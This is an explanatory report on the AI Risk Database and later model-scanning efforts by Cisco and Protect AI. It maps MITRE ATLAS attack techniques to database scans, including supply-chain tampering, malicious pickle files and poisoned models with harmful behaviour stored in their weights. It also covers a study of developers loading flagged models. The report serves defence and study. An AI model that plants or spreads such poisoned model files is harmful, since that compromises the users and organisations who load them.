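ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. Tactics are an attacker's aims, such as stealing data, and techniques are ways of achieving them. In the July 2026 version, MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and rates techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized.

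Several MITRE techniques describe dangers that the database's scans look for. *AI Supply Chain Compromise* covers attackers who get into a system by tampering with the hardware, data, software or models it depends on. The narrower *Model* entry describes an organisation that downloads an open model to fine-tune and, when loading it, runs code saved in the file. *Unsafe AI Artifacts* and *AI Artifacts* both cover the harmful file itself. The second gives pickle as an example and describes how one malicious file in a shared store can affect many systems. *Publish Poisoned Models* covers attackers who upload a harmful model or a harmful copy of an existing one.

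The database's methods cover these techniques only partly:

| ATLAS technique | Closest part of the database | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model (part of AI Supply Chain Compromise) | The list of files in each version, and the reports on linked code | Models whose cards link to the wrong code or to none |
| Unsafe AI Artifacts, and AI Artifacts | The file scan | Unsupported formats and disguised function names |
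| Publish Poisoned Models | The file scan, if the attacker added code | Harmful behaviour stored in the weights |
| Craft Adversarial Data | The adversarial tests behind the risk score | Models with no suitable test data |

This table comes from comparing MITRE's definitions with what each scan does, and MITRE did not produce it. An official mapping may exist for some of the tests, because Cisco (2024) said it had a mapping for all the tests in Robust Intelligence's commercial platform, and the database used a subset of those tests.

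The database covers some risks that fall outside ATLAS. A model can fail on ordinary typing errors, or work less well for some groups of people, even when nobody is attacking it.

A public list of flaws can also help attackers. In one ATLAS technique, Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis, an attacker chooses a target and then looks up published research on the weaknesses of similar models. An attacker could search the AI Risk Database for the same purpose. People usually defend public lists such as CVE by arguing that they help defenders more than attackers. That argument is somewhat weaker for models, because software makers often have a fix ready when they publish a flaw, but an abandoned model may never get one.

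### What Cisco did with the work

Cisco, already an investor in Robust Intelligence, announced in August 2024 that it would buy the company. It reported on 24 September that the purchase was complete, although another Cisco page gives the date as October. The announcement focused on the commercial platform, which Cisco wanted to build into its security and networking products, and did not mention the database.

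Cisco mentioned the AI Risk Database in February 2025, in a post by Anderson and Jesse Munos, a product manager. Cisco had begun protecting customers of two existing products against malicious model files. One of them, Secure Endpoint, runs on employees' computers and blocks a known malicious file when someone tries to open, save or change it, even if the file arrived in a ZIP archive from a shared drive. The other blocks such files when they are sent as email attachments. Anderson and Munos described the research behind this protection and named the database as a tool that the team had released in 2023.

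Anderson and Munos presented the database as an earlier step in the same line of research, but did not claim that Cisco's products used its code or data.

Later in 2025, Cisco's Foundation AI team introduced Cerberus, which scans models as people upload them to Hugging Face. Cisco describes a continuous cycle:

1. Hugging Face notifies Cerberus when someone updates a model or dataset.
2. Cerberus scans the updated files. Its methods include inspecting pickle files and running material in an isolated environment.
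3. It puts any risks it finds into a report, along with each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents.
4. Cisco's security products receive the reports and use them to block files.

A company can use Cisco's web gateway to stop employees from downloading a suspicious model. The company can also block models with certain licences or from suppliers in countries it considers politically sensitive, so a blocked model isn't necessarily dangerous.

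Cerberus looks for some of the same things as the database's 2023 file scan, including `eval` and the `posix` module, which contains `os.system`. This is poor evidence of shared code, since any competent pickle scanner would look for them. Cisco's description of Cerberus does not mention the database. Unlike the database, Cerberus can stop a download without the developer having to look anything up. But its reports go to Cisco's products, so they only benefit people who use those products.

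Cisco took a more public approach with ClamAV, its free antivirus engine. In 2025, it agreed to scan every public file on Hugging Face with an updated version, also free to use, that can detect dangerous code in pickle and PyTorch files. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, said the site had already used ClamAV for a few years, so the main change was in what the program could recognise. ClamAV was presumably the conventional antivirus program that had flagged nothing in 2022.

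According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans files each time someone saves a change and warns visitors if it finds an unsafe one. The site advises the owner to remove the file, but visitors can apparently still download it in the meantime. A file with no label may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so the lack of a warning doesn't always mean the file passed.

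ClamAV is also one of the engines in VirusTotal, whose results appear on the same Hugging Face pages, so two warnings about a file may come from the same engine. The remote-control model that Ali and Case found in spring 2026 shows that scanning every file does not catch every attack immediately.

Anderson co-wrote the announcement of the ClamAV agreement, so at least one person worked on both projects. The announcement doesn't mention the database, and neither does Cisco's *AI supply chain* page, which describes the Hugging Face scanning and the feeds to Cisco's products.

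Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that Cisco released in April 2026. The tool assesses whether two models have a common origin by comparing their architecture, their weights and the way they split text into pieces. The database can't do this because it can match only identical files.

The AI Risk Database is not among the 11 projects on Cisco's 2026 list of open-source tools. Many of those projects concern AI agents, although one generates test files for programs that read pickle files. The omission may mean little, because MITRE hosts the database, and the list also leaves out the Model Provenance Kit.

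### Signs of use

In August 2023, Robust Intelligence said that the database had "become a trusted resource for many companies building on open-source models", but it named none of those companies and gave no visitor numbers. On the same day, Chickowski wrote that the tool was on its way to mainstream use by security teams, and MITRE repeated this forecast on its own website.

There has been little public evidence of use since then. The site was still online in August 2026, and its home page showed five "Top Risk Reports". The first, on the Falcon-40b-instruct jailbreak, had five votes, the second had one, and the other three had none. If MITRE ranks the reports by votes, as the order suggests, no other report had any, and the total was six votes in more than three years.

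All five reports also seem to have come from people who helped build the database. Indiana University filed four, and the Falcon report came from an account called `drhyrum`, which presumably belongs to Hyrum Anderson. Outsiders may have filed others, but none had reached the top of the list, even though a report needed almost no votes to get there.

The site's privacy policy, dated 19 April 2023, had not changed either. It still gave the old web address and named Robust Intelligence, which Cisco had bought two years earlier, as the company responsible for European users' personal data. Users still had to send deletion requests to Robust Intelligence's support address.

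The setup instructions for the code were also out of date. In a copy from January 2025, MITRE told users to install version 1 of a tool called Docker Compose, a version its developers had stopped updating in mid-2023.

But these signs measure participation and upkeep, and many people could be looking up models without voting or filing a report. Few users of any website do either. A company could also run its own copy of the code without anyone outside knowing. At least one outside researcher, Fetterman, has used the database, taking a sample of files from it for the Splunk article.

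Whoever runs the site could probably tell how much the database is used, since the privacy policy says the site may record which pages visitors view and when. MITRE's home page describes the database as continuously updated but doesn't give the date of the latest scan or a current count of models, which would help support that description. Most likely a few people consult the database and hardly anyone contributes to it.

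### Insights DB and warnings on the hub

Protect AI took a different approach with Insights DB by putting warnings where people choose models. It partnered with Hugging Face in October 2024 and said that its scanner, Guardian, would check every model on the hub. Warnings appear on each model's page, with fuller reports in Insights DB. By 1 April 2025, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

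Hugging Face had sent Insights DB 226 million requests in the previous 30 days, or about 87 per second. The site's software makes these requests automatically, so the total doesn't measure how many people read the warnings. But it shows that Insights DB's results were built into the site, as the AI Risk Database's never were.

Protect AI also had a stronger way of attracting reports, a bug bounty programme called huntr that pays researchers for the flaws they find. It received more than 200 reports on model files in about six months. The AI Risk Database offered contributors votes and a place on a leaderboard, which was probably too little to attract many people. Insights DB has also remained in use since the security company Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes huntr as the company's own community and directs customers of a paid product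 to Insights DB.

Insights DB is narrower than the AI Risk Database. It covers threats in model files but doesn't score models on fairness or on how well they handle typing errors. Protect AI also flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for, so most of the 51,700 models could be harmless.

In their October 2026 study of how developers use flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues used Insights DB as it stood in January 2026. Their list of 16,977 models was far shorter than Protect AI's earlier total, perhaps because that total included models that were merely suspicious. Open-source projects mentioned 3,757 of the 16,977 models, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. Some mentions are harmless. The most frequently mentioned model, for example, is one Hugging Face made for testing software.

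To see how developers used the models, the researchers analyzed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They replaced each flagged model's name with a marker, converted the code into a graph of how data moves through the program, and searched for the most common patterns around the marker. In some patterns, the code passed the name straight to a loading function. In others, it first stored the name in a variable or sent it through another function. In the remaining patterns, the code loaded the model only under some condition, such as when no copy had been downloaded.

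None of those conditions was a security check, such as comparing a file's hash with a trusted value. But the method looks for what many projects have in common, so it could miss an unusual check.

The researchers also found 553 cases where the code loaded models in a way that exposed users to the specific flaw in the warning. In 272 of them, the loading function had no safeguard against unsafe pickle files, and in 261 the developer had turned off an available safeguard or not set it. The 261 figure may be too high because it includes calls to `torch.load` that leave out `weights_only`, a setting that restricts what a pickle file can do. PyTorch has turned that setting on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, so the same call is safer with a recent version.

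Developers might have used the flagged models even more if Hugging Face had displayed no warnings. The study does not rule this out, because Nguyen and colleagues did not compare flagged models with similar unflagged ones.

They recommend putting warnings in the software that downloads models, particularly `hf_hub_download`, a function that many machine learning libraries use. A program that fetches a model by name never opens the model's web page, so the person running it may not see a warning there, let alone one on a separate website.
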